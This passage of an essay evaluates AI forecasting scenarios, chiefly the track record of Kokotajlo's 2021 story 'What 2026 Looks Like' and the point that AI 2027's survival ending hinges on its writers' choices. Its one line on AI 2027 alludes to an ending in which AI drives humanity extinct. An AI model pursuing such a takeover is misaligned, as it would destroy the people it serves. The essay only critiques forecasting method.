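A scenario's writers decide what happens in it, so a policy that succeeds in the story may succeed only because they wanted it to. In AI 2027, humanity survives instead of going extinct because two committee members change their votes. Testing a policy properly would take several scenarios by people who disagree. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for alternatives, and titotal wrote one called "Slopworld", though not as a forecast. Lifland was disappointed by how little good work of this kind followed.

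### The record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

The longest track record for a scenario of this type belongs to "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo posted in August 2021. It describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues list four successes, all from more than a year before the release of ChatGPT:

- AI models would reason in text before answering.
- Developers would improve answers by spending more computing power on each one.
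- Governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips.
- Companies would spend $100 million on a single training run.

Predicting the export controls was especially impressive, because a political decision can't be extrapolated from trends in computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that the story got many things wrong, but they don't list the errors. One error is that AI doesn't match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy until 2025, whereas Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. In the story, the internet also divides into rival political territories, each with its own AI-assisted censorship and propaganda, but nothing so extreme had happened by late 2026. A list of successes chosen afterwards by the forecaster's own team can't show how often the story was right. To measure that, someone independent would have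 to extract and score every claim.

Even a good score would be weak evidence about scenarios in general, because people remember the ones that did well. If 20 people had written similar stories in 2021, and each had a 10% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. Kokotajlo's specific predictions make luck a less likely explanation, but they may be better evidence of his skill than of the value of writing scenarios. His dates have been less stable than his descriptions. According to the AI Futures Project, in 2018 his median date for AGI was around 2070, and by the time he wrote the story it had fallen to about 2029.

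The 2021 story also stops about three years before that median. It covers chatbots, chips and politics in a period when people still did most AI research, so its successes are evidence that Kokotajlo could predict developments leading up to automated research, but not that he can predict how fast AI will improve once it does the research itself.
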